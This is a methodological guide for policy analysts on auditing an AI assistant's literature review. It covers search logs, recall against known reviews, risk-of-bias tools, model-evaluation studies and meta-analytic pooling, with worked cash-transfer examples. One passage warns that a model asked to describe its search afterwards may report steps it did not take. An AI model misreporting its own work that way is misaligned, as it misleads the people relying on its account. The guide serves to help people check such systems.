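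A test of ImpactAI shows that better retrieval can make a large difference. The World Bank's *The evidence AI leaves behind* (November 2026) describes how the tool's developers took 29 systematic reviews, listed the trials in them that ImpactAI's database also held, and compared two ways of finding those trials. In a metadata search, a model translates the question into catalogue labels such as "cash transfer" and retrieves everything filed under them. In a semantic search, software converts the question and each trial result into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. It retrieves the closest results, and a language model then reads each one and rejects those that only sound relevant.

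| Search | Share of known trials found | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 45% | 6 seconds |
| Semantic, with model screening | 85% | 77 seconds |
| Both combined | 88% | Not reported |

The metadata search failed where the catalogue had no label for part of the question. For example, one user asked what helps households recover from natural disasters, but the catalogue had labels for drought and conflict and none for natural disasters in general. In the developers' tests of the semantic search, the model found about 83% of the known trials when it screened 1,000 results and 85% when it screened 2,500, so screening even more would probably not find many of the rest.

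These percentages count only trials that were already in the database, which held 7,354 at the time. If a database holds 70% of the eligible trials and a search finds 88% of those, it has found about 62% of all eligible trials. ImpactAI also covers only randomised trials, so it omits other study designs that much policy research relies on. On its website for the tool, the World Bank promises users "all the randomized trials that inform your question", but even the best search in the test missed some.

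### Ask for the search log

The analyst should first ask for the search log. It should list every query, the source and date of each search, how many results the assistant looked at, which ones it opened, whether it had the full text, and what it rejected and why. Human reviewers report much the same information under PRISMA. Where possible, she should take the log from the system's own record of its activity, because a model asked to describe its search afterwards may report steps it did not take.

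An analyst can quickly spot several problems in the log. If every query resembles "benefits of cash transfers", the assistant was searching for favorable results. If it searched only the open web, it probably missed studies in economics and education databases. If it stopped after finding eight studies that agreed, a longer search might have found some that didn't. The analyst can also compare the assistant's search terms with those of an existing review. Wills, who designs searches for review teams, looks for earlier reviews on the same population or intervention and adapts their published search strings. A synonym that appears in one of those strings but not in the log is a possible gap.

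A result count means less in a semantic search than in a conventional database search. A conventional search returns every record that contains the specified words, so "412 results" means that 412 records matched. A semantic search can rank every document in the collection by how close it is to the question, and the number it displays then depends on where the software cuts off the list. Tay (2026), in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?*, warns against treating the two counts as equivalent.

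The rejected studies should be checked separately, but such a check can easily give too much reassurance, as a RAND study shows. In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to screen 43,480 articles for a review of policies on the opioid crisis. GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of them, and two reviewers found no mistakes in a random sample of 100 exclusions. People then read the articles that GPT-4 had kept and judged 608 of them relevant.

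The check measured the share of exclusions that were wrong, which is not the same as recall. It found no errors in 100 articles, but the true error rate could still be as high as 4%. So many articles were excluded that even a tiny error rate would matter.

| Exclusions that were wrong | Relevant articles lost | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 417 | 59% |
| 4% | About 1,670 | 27% |

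GPT-4 may have excluded very few eligible studies, but the sample was too small to tell. To show that recall was at least 90%, the team would have needed to check roughly 1,850 exclusions without finding an error. An easier method is to mix studies already known to be eligible into the pile and count how many the model keeps. The RAND team could have used the studies included in the earlier review it was updating. The test also left out 2,375 records that had no abstract. An analyst whose topic depends on government reports, which may lack abstracts, should find out how her AI assistant handles records without them.

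### Compare the list with a known review

The second check gives the analyst an estimate of recall. She finds a good systematic review on the same or a similar question, keeps the included studies that fit her own question, and counts how many the assistant found. *BibliZap*, an evaluation of a citation-searching tool, gives 90% as a common target for systematic reviews and 80% as a practical one for rapid reviews. Recall is only half of the error formula, so she should also compare the average effect the review reports for the missed studies with the average for the studies the assistant found. If the two are close, 70% recall may be good enough for a briefing.

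A reader should separate studies the assistant never found from those it found and rejected, because the remedies differ. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit missed 125 included studies. It never retrieved 91 of them, and it retrieved the other 34 but screened them out. Different search terms might recover the 91, and looser criteria might recover the 34. One study met every criterion, but Elicit rejected it because it scored 4.8 and the cut-off required a score above 4.8.

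An assistant that finds the existing review can copy its reference list, so its recall in this comparison will look excellent even if it did little searching. People who formally evaluate assistants therefore try to block access to existing reviews. Copying from a good review is fine for an analyst writing a briefing, but it doesn't show whether the assistant can find studies published since that review. She can test that separately by checking whether it finds a few recent studies she already knows.

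The review itself is not complete either. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies* reports that, for one review, a conventional search of the medical database MEDLINE found only 58% of the relevant records. One librarian using a word-frequency tool found 84%, and another using the same tool found 39%. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original teams had missed, including four randomised trials that were in neither of the two main medical databases. According to *Searching smarter, not harder*, semantic tools can find such studies because they can retrieve a relevant paper that uses none of the expected keywords. So when the assistant cites a study that the review lacks, the analyst should read the study before calling the citation a mistake.

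### Repeat the query in other words and on other days

A single search doesn't show how much the result depends on chance or phrasing. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) audited four widely available tools over 16 runs to examine both. Each run could return up to 20 records, which Kudelka compared with a librarian's baseline search of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Kudelka recorded whether each reference had a DOI, whether the DOI led to the right paper, whether the details were accurate and how much the list changed between runs.

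Requests in ordinary language often produced fewer records than asked for, recurring reference errors and little overlap with the baseline. The cap of 20 records may account for part of the low overlap. Turning the request into a Boolean query, which joins exact terms with AND and OR, produced more complete runs and more traceable references. The lists still changed between repeated runs, so a user could get a different body of evidence by repeating the search, even if every reference in the first list was correct.

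Some of this variation comes from how the systems work. Tay explains that a language model's output can vary slightly even at its most consistent settings, because of rounding and how computers divide the calculation. If the model then writes a different query, the search retrieves different papers. Search results also depend on the instructions given to the model. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), researchers had a model write search strategies for 81 published reviews. Average recall was 62%, and 18 strategies found none of the target studies. When the prompt made the model first extract the population, intervention, comparison and outcome, average recall rose to 87% and only three strategies found none. The researchers excluded reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, so broad policy topics would probably be harder.

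The analyst can run at least three versions of her question in fresh sessions on different days. One should be worded neutrally, another should use different names for the policy, such as "social assistance payments" or "unconditional grants", and a third should ask for evidence that transfers fail to raise attendance. She then pools the eligible studies from all the runs and checks whether the average effect changes.

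Two runs also give a rough estimate of how many eligible studies exist. Suppose each run finds six, and five appear in both. The second run found five-sixths of the first run's studies. If it found the same share of all eligible studies, the total would be 6 ÷ (5/6), or about seven. In the constructed example, the true number is ten. Runs of the same system tend to miss the same studies, so this method usually underestimates the total, and two nearly identical lists do not show that the search is complete.

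### Search by hand for null results

The fourth check targets the studies that would do most to change a favourable answer. In the constructed example, these are the four that average +1. An hour is enough to try several places where such results tend to end up:

- trial registries, where a study that finished years ago without a published paper is worth an email to the researchers;
- the evaluation offices of ministries, development banks and large charities;
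- working-paper series in economics;
- studies of the same programme that focus on another outcome, such as household income, and report attendance only in a table.

Searching for phrases such as "no significant effect" and "did not increase" can help find missing studies, as can searching in the languages of the countries concerned. The analyst must still apply the same eligibility criteria as before. She should add every eligible study she finds, including any that favour the policy, because adding only disappointing results would bias the estimate downwards. She should also record each study's margin of error.

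### Trace citations

Finally, the analyst reads the reference lists of the included studies to find earlier work, and uses a citation index to find later papers that cite the included studies. This can recover studies that describe the same policy in unfamiliar words. Tools such as BibliZap automate this process and repeat it for several rounds on the papers they find.

Citation tracing, like ranking by prominence, can easily miss a paper that nobody cites. It works better if the starting points include null results, grey reports and studies from different disciplines as well as the best-known trials, because a little-cited report may cite others like it.

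The analyst can stop when a full round of tracing adds no eligible study. If the deadline comes first, she can use the recall estimate from the known review to calculate how poor the missing results would have to be to reverse the recommendation. She can then put that figure in the briefing next to the estimated effect.

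## Checking how the bias of each study was assessed

Even a search that finds every eligible study will include some badly conducted ones, so the analyst needs to assess each study's risk of bias before counting it towards the answer. Reviewers use standard questionnaires, such as RoB 2 for randomised trials and ROBINS-I for studies that compare a policy with an alternative without random assignment. An AI assistant often just names the study's design or adds an adjective such as "rigorous".

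### What RoB 2 asks about a trial

RoB 2 divides bias into five domains. Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance 2019* (2019) requires reviewers to assess all five and add no others, because together they cover every type of bias that can affect a trial's result.

| Domain | What could go wrong in a trial of cash transfers |
|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Officials redraw the lottery until a favoured village wins |
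| Deviations from the intended intervention | A charity starts paying families in the villages that lost |
| Missing outcome data | Girls who leave school also vanish from the attendance records |
| Measurement of the outcome | Teachers who want the programme to continue mark absent girls as present |
| Selection of the reported result | Researchers measure attendance in four ways and publish the most flattering |

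In each domain the reviewer answers a few signalling questions, which lead to a judgement of "low risk of bias", "some concerns" or "high risk of bias". *RoB 2*, the paper that introduced the tool, explains that these domain judgements then lead to an overall judgement on one result. For example, if a trial measures attendance by unannounced visits and housework by asking parents, only the housework result is in doubt. Governments often draw lots among villages rather than individual children, so policy reviewers frequently need the tool's variant for cluster-randomised trials, which Cochrane covers in a separate chapter of its handbook.

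### What ROBINS-I asks about other studies

The current version of ROBINS-I dates from 20 November 2025. In *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies*, Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025) ask the reviewer to begin by describing a "target trial", an imaginary randomised trial of the same policy with the same comparison and eligibility rules. This trial need not be ethical or feasible. Bias is the difference between the study's result and the target trial's result that is not due to chance.

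The reviewer also lists the important confounding factors before looking at individual studies. For cash transfers, these factors predict both who receives the money and how often children attend school, such as parents' education. She can then notice which factors a study failed to control for.

The reviewer starts with two quick checks that can end the assessment early. A result is at critical risk of bias if the researchers made no attempt to control for confounding and the potential for it is large, or if they measured the outcome inappropriately. Otherwise the reviewer works through six domains and rates the risk of bias in each as low, moderate, serious or critical. Reviewers should generally leave results at critical risk of bias out of a synthesis. In the confounding domain, even the best rating carries the caveat "except for concerns about uncontrolled confounding", because a study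 without random assignment can never rule out such confounding.

An appraisal with seven domains follows an older version of ROBINS-I. The ROBINS-I V2 development group (2024) launched version 2 with a separate domain for deviations from the intended intervention, but the 2025 document dropped it. Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* (2025) notes that the 2016 tool omitted immortal time bias, which version 2 covers. This bias can arise when researchers count a family as treated only if it stayed in the programme for two years, because such a family cannot, by definition, have dropped out early.

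### Why "quasi-experimental" is not an assessment

The label "quasi-experimental" covers difference-in-differences, regression discontinuity, instrumental variables and some much looser comparisons. At best, the analyst can learn from the name of the design which assumption has to hold. She still has to check whether it does, and whether missing records or selective reporting biased the result anyway. Randomised trials can also be at high risk of bias. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026), a panel of three people rated 50 randomised medical trials and judged 11 of them to be at high risk.

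Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that the outcome would have changed equally in both places without the policy. Any difference between those changes biases the estimate by the same amount. In the earlier example of two provinces, the estimated effect was 6 percentage points because attendance rose by 10 points in the province with the policy and by 4 in the other. If attendance in the first province would have risen by 7 points without the policy, the true effect is 3 points.

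Nobody can observe what attendance would have been without the transfers, so the researchers should plot attendance in both provinces for several years before the transfers began and list any other policies that started at the same time. A test that finds "no significant difference" in the earlier trends does not prove the trends were the same. If its margin of error is 2 points a year, the trends could still diverge by 4 points over a two-year programme, two-thirds of the estimated effect. When provinces introduce transfers in different years, the analyst should also check whether the researchers used provinces that already had transfers as the comparison, since attendance there may still be changing because of the policy.

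For a regression discontinuity, the main worries are that families may adjust their scores and that other benefits may use the same cut-off. The researchers should show how many families have each score. If 300 families score 39 and qualify, but only 120 score 41 and don't, someone is probably adjusting the scores. Parents' education and earlier attendance should not jump at the cut-off. The estimate should stay roughly the same when the researchers use a narrower or wider band of scores.

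With an instrumental variable, the instrument must affect attendance only through the transfers, and it must not share a cause with attendance. A small violation can do a lot of damage:

error = direct effect of the instrument on attendance ÷ change in the share of families enrolled

In the earlier example, living near the enrolment office raised enrolment by 40 percentage points and attendance by 2, which gave an estimate of 5 points. If 1 of those 2 points comes from a better school near the office, the error is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 points, which is half the estimate. If living nearby raised enrolment by only 10 percentage points, the same school effect would cause an error of 10 points. The researchers should therefore show that the instrument changes enrolment substantially and that families near the office and far from it are otherwise alike. They can also check whether distance already predicted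 attendance before the programme existed. No test can prove that the instrument affects attendance only through enrolment, so the researchers also have to argue this from what they know about the place.

An assistant that has only repeated a study's own assurances about bias tends to reuse the abstract's wording and cite no test that the study could have failed.

| Design | Repeats the authors | Reports evidence |
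|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | "The parallel trends assumption is satisfied" | "Attendance moved together from 2015 to 2020, but one province built schools in 2021" |
| Regression discontinuity | "The authors exploit a sharp eligibility cut-off" | "Far more families score 39 than 41" |
| Instrumental variable | "Distance provides as-good-as-random variation" | "Distance predicted attendance two years before transfers began" |

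The analyst can ask the assistant which result in the paper would have looked different if the assumption were false, and where it appears. She should then check the paper, because the assistant can make up a plausible answer here too.

### One study, assessed in full and in one line

Study D is a made-up example. In 2021 a province began unconditional monthly payments to poor rural families. Researchers followed 1,200 girls there and 1,200 in a neighbouring province without payments. Over two years, attendance rose by 10 percentage points in the first province and by 4 in the second, so the researchers reported an effect of 6 points. They adjusted for household income and parents' education.

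The target trial would randomize poor rural families with daughters aged 11 to 16. The reviewer lists income, parents' education, distance to school and other spending on schools as confounding factors. The researchers tried to control for confounding and used a suitable measure of attendance, so the reviewer continues the assessment.

| ROBINS-I domain | What the reviewer finds | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
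| Confounding | The paper has one earlier year of data, so no trend to compare, and the first province built 40 schools in 2021 | Serious |
| Classification of interventions | Payment records from the start date show who was in the programme | Low |
| Selection into the study or analysis | The researchers dropped families that stopped collecting payments, with no similar rule in the neighbouring province | Serious |
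| Missing data | Attendance records are missing for 15% of girls in the first province and 5% in the second, without explanation | Moderate |
| Measurement of the outcome | Both provinces use the same registers, and unannounced visits confirm them | Low |
| Selection of the reported result | The researchers published no analysis plan and give results only for girls, although they also collected data on boys | Moderate |

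Because two domains are rated serious, the overall risk of bias is at least serious. Reviewers can also use ROBINS-I to predict the direction of the bias. Here the estimate is probably too high, because new schools would raise attendance even without the programme, and the families that left the programme may be those whose daughters left school.

An assistant might write, "A rigorous quasi-experimental study that controlled for household characteristics found that cash transfers raised girls' attendance by 6 percentage points." Everything in that sentence except "rigorous" is accurate, but an official reading it wouldn't learn that 40 schools opened in the same year. One sentence is enough to say that the effect is probably smaller than 6 points because the province also built schools and the researchers dropped families that left.

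### How well models appraise studies

Models do well on appraisal questions when the answer is written in the paper, but less well when they have to judge whether the researchers did enough. *Large Language Models for Full-Text Methods Assessment* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 180 psychology and psychiatry articles that used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. The claim that transfers raise attendance by reducing girls' housework is a mediation claim. Two experts had already answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each article's methods and settled their disagreements.

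GPT-5 and o3, both OpenAI models from 2025, matched the agreed answers 87.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for individual experts before discussion and 97.7% for the best expert. The experts' scores are somewhat inflated because their own answers helped form the agreed ones. High accuracy can also be misleading, because few articles met the more demanding criteria and a model could score well by nearly always answering "no". When judging whether the researchers had controlled for other variables measured after the exposure, the models were more than 86% accurate, but only 15% to 30% of their "yes" answers were correct, compared with 89% for the best expert.

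Many of the errors came from cue words. GPT-5 classified one analysis as randomised because its data came from a randomised trial, although the analysis used only measurements from before the treatment. Models also took the word "longitudinal" in a discussion of a paper's limitations as evidence of a longitudinal design, and they credited routine "sensitivity analyses" of cut-off scores as tests of the causal assumptions. Prompts with definitions and examples made GPT-5 much better at recognising formal causal mediation methods, but hardly helped it judge whether researchers had discussed or tested their assumptions.

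*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) reports more favourable results. Three specialists each appraised 24 papers on a virus that might cause breast cancer, and the researchers put the same questions to four models in November 2025. At least two of the three specialists agreed on 83% of the questions with fixed answers. Adding GPT-5 to the group did not lower overall agreement, though 24 papers are too few to reliably detect a modest difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the specialists, giving 8 out of 10 on a scale of causal criteria to a paper that only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates.

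Appraising methods was harder for both the specialists and the models. The specialists often named different strengths and weaknesses in the same paper, and the models tended to leave out whether the sample was large enough. One human reader had noted 13 contradictions within the papers. GPT-5 found one of them when given the full texts, plus five that the reader had missed, but it found 12 of the 13 when given only the relevant passages. An analyst will therefore probably get better answers by asking about one table or section at a time, but she has to know which passages to compare. Only one person looked for contradictions, so these figures can't be compared with how often human readers agree.

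Simple percentages can mislead in tests of risk-of-bias ratings, because two raters who call most trials low risk will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore often report kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If each rater calls 80% of trials low risk and 20% high risk, they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

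Several recent studies compared how models and human reviewers apply the standard tools. Gandhi and colleagues tested o3 on their 50 trials. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading medical journals. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) used o3-mini-high, a smaller reasoning model. For *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues trained a small open model on 4,321 earlier judgements made with RoB 1, the predecessor of RoB 2. For non-randomised studies, Wang, Murad and Rajjo tested Claude, Gemini and GPT models in 2026 on an older version of ROBINS-I.

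| Test | Tool and sample | Models with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | RoB 2, 50 trials | Kappa 0.23 | Kappa 0.56 within the panel, 0.36 between the panel and published reviews |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 2, 100 trials | Kappa 0.06 to 0.13 | Kappa 0.15 to 0.20, from earlier research |
| Lai and colleagues | RoB 2, 29 trials | 73% to 76% of domain ratings | Not measured |
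| Li and colleagues | RoB 1, 161 judgements | 73% to 74% | 93% |
| Wang, Murad and Rajjo | ROBINS-I, 171 studies | 40% overall for the best model | No separate figure; the test kept only ratings on which two human teams agreed |

The kappas are not directly comparable, because Gandhi and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses and Nyrhi and colleagues did not. Human reviewers often agree poorly on RoB 2 too. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers re-rated 46 trials that Cochrane reviewers had already assessed, and their judgements differed significantly from Cochrane's, so a model that disagrees with one published rating is not necessarily wrong. The ROBINS-I result is harder to explain by human disagreement, since two human teams had independently reached the same rating in every case the models were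 tested on.

An analyst also cannot correct a model simply by assuming it is too strict. Gandhi and colleagues' model rated 17 trials as high risk and the panel rated 11, but only five trials were on both lists. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) also found models harsher than people, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on the cancer papers.

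Checking the model's quotations won't catch most of its errors either. Lai and colleagues examined 74 disagreements between their model and Cochrane reviewers. In 55, the model had found the same facts as the reviewers but judged them differently. Asking the model the same question twice is not a safeguard. In a test by Wang, Murad and Rajjo, Claude repeated its own rating 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the domain, but matched the human rating only 14% to 69% of the time.

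People who check a model's judgements can miss most of its errors. In Li and colleagues' test, two clinicians checked every judgement against the source text, but one corrected only 13 of the model's 42 errors and the other 18 of 43. They never changed a correct judgement to a wrong one, and their corrections raised accuracy to between 82% and 85%. No clinicians rated the trials without the model's answers, so it is unclear whether seeing those answers first made the errors harder to notice. As a precaution, the analyst can use the model to find the relevant passages, then judge each domain herself before she looks at the model's judgements.

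All these results come from health and psychology research. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, another test on medical trials, excluded reviews on public health or welfare. The named models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Some published scores may also be too high. *Large language models for systematic reviews* (2026), a review of such evaluations, found that almost none described safeguards to keep the test data from influencing how researchers set up the model.

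### Scoring studies by their design

Policy Atlas, an open-source tool from the British innovation foundation Nesta, rates the evidence it finds for policymakers. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes how the team first used an LLM judge, a language model that gave each document up to five stars using a rubric. The ratings were inconsistent, the judge handled different types of document poorly, and users often could not tell how it had produced a score.

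The team replaced the judge with explicit rules. GPT-5.2 assigns each document to an evidence category based on its title and abstract. The category determines a base score, from one star for expert opinion to five for a systematic review. Further rules adjust the score, for example by lowering it if a causal study has a small sample. Users can see the category and the model's explanation, so they can challenge a mistake. For a group of documents on similar policies, the tool starts from the highest qualifying score and caps it in certain cases, such as when there is only one study.

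GPT-5.2 chose the right category for 76.7% of 90 documents that people had labelled. With so few documents, the margin of error is about 9 points. The team also used these documents to choose among several models and prompts, so GPT-5.2's score may be a little too high. Nesta does not report how often the labellers agreed with each other.

Even if every study were classified correctly, most of the risk-of-bias assessment would still need to be done. Abstracts rarely include the earlier attendance trends or the number of families on each side of a cut-off. Policy Atlas also gives randomised trials and quasi-experimental studies the same base score, which the team accepted as less precise in order to keep the scale simple. Study D would therefore get the same base score as a well-run trial, despite the 40 new schools and the dropped families. Similarly, a systematic review would start with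 five stars even if it had been done carelessly.

The categories are more useful for deciding what to read first. The analyst can use them to find the studies that claim to identify a cause, then properly assess the three or four that the conclusion mainly depends on. She can add each study's key assumption, the evidence for it and the likely direction of any bias to her notes beside the claim record.

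## Checking how the studies were combined and weighted

Once the analyst has notes on the bias of each main study, she can check how the assistant combined their results into one answer. A phrase such as "most studies find" may hide a miscopied number, a poor method of combining results, or both. She can redo most of the calculation in a spreadsheet, as long as the numbers she enters are correct.

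### Match each number to its result

To combine studies, she needs each one's estimated effect and standard error, along with the outcome, group, comparison and date they describe. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. The 95% interval, the usual margin of error, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. An economics paper may print forty estimates in one table, with a column for each version of the statistical model, so it is easy to copy a number accurately but pick an estimate for a different question.

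Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, measured how often models make this kind of mistake. They tested the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields, from civil engineering to social science. The tasks ranged from extracting single facts to extracting complete records that linked a predictor, an outcome, a statistical method, any conditions and an effect size. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

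| What the models had to extract | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Study population | 0.35 |
| Predictor and outcome as a pair | 0.26 |
| The pair with its statistical method | 0.21 |
| The complete record with its effect size | 0.00 |

The models usually identified the separate pieces but linked them wrongly. Tan and D'Souza describe four types of error, shown here with invented examples about cash transfers.

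| Error | Example | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | Attendance becomes the predictor and transfers the outcome | 688 of 4,430 wrong records |
| Wrong analysis | The effect for boys appears beside girls | 518 of 2,403 wrong records |
| Lost results | The model returns five estimates from a table of forty | Recall fell from 45% in papers with 1 to 5 results to 32% in papers with 31 or more |
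| Amplified errors | One missing study changes the average | The models correctly counted the studies with samples over 100 only 20% of the time |

The F1 score of 0.00 is hard to reconcile with the recall figures for the same task, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the models found at least a third of the complete records, F1 could round to zero only if about 399 of every 400 records they returned were wrong. A single expert wrote the answer key, and the models could not run code or use other tools. The drop in scores from single facts to linked records is more convincing, because both models showed it in all five fields. Both also scored higher when given one paper at a time, so the analyst should ask for extraction paper by paper.

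Newer models can be very accurate on a narrow task. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), researchers had models extract from 18 articles how strongly molecules bind calcium. The three best models averaged 97.1% on the binding strengths, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.5%. The models' answers also revealed several errors in the original dataset. But the models often returned unrequested results that a researcher would have to check.

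Policy evaluations probably have more in common with the farming trials that Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used as a test in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* One trial of growing two crops together may report dozens of measurements across sites, seasons and treatments. Six open models extracted data from 90 papers on such trials, and the best approach scored 0.577 out of 1. When the researchers repeated a published analysis with the extracted data, most combinations of model and method got the direction of the relationship right but not its size. With a similar error in a briefing, a finance ministry would know the direction of a policy's effect but misjudge the return on its spending.

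The analyst should check the most important numbers against the original papers, especially numbers taken from a figure, an appendix or a long table. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an AI system for combining studies, reports that the system cannot reliably read any of these. It also describes the confidence scores that the model attaches to its extractions as uncalibrated, so a high score is not a reason to skip this check.

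Standard errors need to be checked as carefully as effects because they determine how much weight each study gets. Suppose a trial assigns 400 girls individually, 200 to each group, and attendance has a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 2 points. If an assistant mistakenly records the standard deviation as the standard error, the trial will get a hundredth of its proper weight. When a government draws lots among villages, the standard error is often too small instead. Girls in the same village share a teacher and roads, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 girls from different places. With 50 girls per village and a modest correlation of 0.05 within villages, a standard error that ignores the villages is too small by a factor of 1.9, and the trial gets about three and a half times its proper weight.

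### Pool the estimates instead of counting verdicts

The simplest way to pool results is the fixed-effect method, which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. Each study's weight is the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard error:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

pooled estimate = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights

standard error of the pooled estimate = 1 ÷ √(sum of weights)

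Here are three constructed trials of cash transfers, with effects on attendance in percentage points.

| Trial | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval | Weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | −0.9 to 8.9 | 0.160 | 31% |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | −0.9 to 10.9 | 0.111 | 21% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −0.9 to 6.9 | 0.250 | 48% |

All three intervals include zero, so no trial's result is statistically significant on its own. An assistant that counts significant results will write that none of the three trials found a significant effect, and an official will conclude that transfers don't work. The pooled estimate is (0.160 × 4 + 0.111 × 5 + 0.250 × 3) ÷ 0.521, or about 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 and a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 6.4. Together, the trials are fairly good evidence that transfers raise attendance.

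Counting how many studies found a significant effect, instead of pooling their estimates, is a mistake reviewers call vote counting. Collecting more small trials does not fix it. If the true effect is 4 points and every trial has a standard error of 2.5, only about 36% of trials will be significant. Of ten such trials, six would typically be reported as "no significant effect" and four as "increase". Pooling the ten estimates would give a standard error of 0.8 and leave little doubt that the effect is positive.

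Phrases such as "seven of ten studies" and "the evidence is mixed" are warning signs. Two trials can both estimate a rise of 4 points, with only the larger one reaching statistical significance. An assistant that says these trials conflict has mistaken a difference in sample size for a difference in results.

### When effects differ between places

A policy rarely has exactly the same effect everywhere. Heterogeneity is variation in the true effects, beyond the chance variation in the estimates. A random-effects model allows for it by adding the estimated variance of the true effects, called tau², to each study's own variance:

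weight = 1 ÷ ((standard error)² + tau²)

In the example above, the three effects differ by less than chance would normally produce, so the estimate of tau² is zero and both methods give 3.7. But three trials are too few to show that the effect is the same everywhere.

The choice between a fixed-effect and a random-effects model matters much more when the results disagree. Suppose a large trial finds a rise of 1 point with a standard error of 0.5, and a small one finds a rise of 9 points with a standard error of 2. The fixed-effect estimate is 1.5, because the large trial has 94% of the weight. A standard estimate of tau² is about 30, which is much larger than either trial's own variance. The random-effects model therefore gives the trials nearly equal weight, and its estimate is 4.8, with an interval from −3.1 to 12.6.

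Neither average is much use to an official. I², the share of the variation between estimates that goes beyond chance, is 93% here, so it is more useful to ask why the trials differ. The small trial may have taken place where school fees kept girls at home. It may also have been published only because its result was striking, in which case the random-effects model increases the bias by giving that trial more weight.

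*IMF Programs and Growth* (2026) reanalyses research on whether International Monetary Fund programmes help economies grow. Pooling every estimate gave a positive effect of 0.257, with an interval that excluded zero. Among the studies with stronger causal designs, however, one standard method of estimating tau² gave a positive effect and another a slightly negative one. If an assistant reports a pooled estimate from varied studies, the analyst should therefore ask which method it used and whether other methods give similar results.

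Even a well-calculated average may predict the next study poorly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) predicted each study's result from a random-effects weighted average of the others, in 47 combinations of policy and outcome. These predictions seemed less accurate than language models' forecasts, although the two methods were tested on different samples of studies.

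### When not to pool

Some studies should not be averaged together, such as those that compare cash with different alternatives. Putting enrolment and attendance on a common scale doesn't make them the same outcome. Pooling also cannot remove a bias that the studies share. If ten studies compare families who applied for transfers with families who didn't, the pooled estimate will still be wrong, even though its interval is narrow.

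Often reviewers can't pool the estimates simply because half the reports give no standard error. They then write a structured narrative synthesis, which has no pooled estimate but still follows rules. They group the studies by policy, comparison and outcome, preferably in a way they chose before seeing the results. They tabulate every effect in the same unit, with its interval if there is one, and describe the range and median. They give more prominence to studies at lower risk of bias and look for reasons the results differ.

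They may also count how many effects point in each direction, ignoring statistical significance. This avoids the error in the three-trial example, where all three effects are positive, but it provides only weak evidence. If transfers did nothing, all three trials would still show positive effects by chance one time in eight. A direction count also doesn't show whether the rise is half a point or ten points.

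An AI assistant's prose may look like a narrative synthesis because it discusses studies one after another. To check whether it is one, the analyst can ask for the grouping rule and the full table of studies. If the table contains eleven studies and the assistant discusses four at length, she should ask why it chose those four.

### Look for evidence counted twice

Researchers often publish several papers from one trial, such as a working paper, a journal article and a follow-up on test scores. An assistant that treats each paper as a new study will overstate how much evidence there is. Counting trial 2 from the example twice raises the pooled estimate only from 3.7 to 4.0, but it also raises the lower end of the interval from 1.0 to 1.5, so the main harm is that the result looks more certain than it is.

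The analyst can sort the cited papers by country, programme, years and sample size to find those that report the same trial. Two papers about 200 villages in the same district between 2018 and 2020 are probably from the same trial, and a shared trial registration number confirms it. Several estimates from one paper usually describe the same children, so a paper that reports 30 estimates should not count 30 times as much as a paper that reports one.

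Software can help with the sorting. *SLIDERS* (Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts extracted results into a database, groups records that seem to concern the same finding, and checks the source passages before merging them. It keeps results for different arms of a trial separate. On two large collections, of celebrity biographies and company filings, it chose the correct value about 80% of the time when that value was among the candidates. The system is useful for finding duplicates, but a person should still approve the merges.

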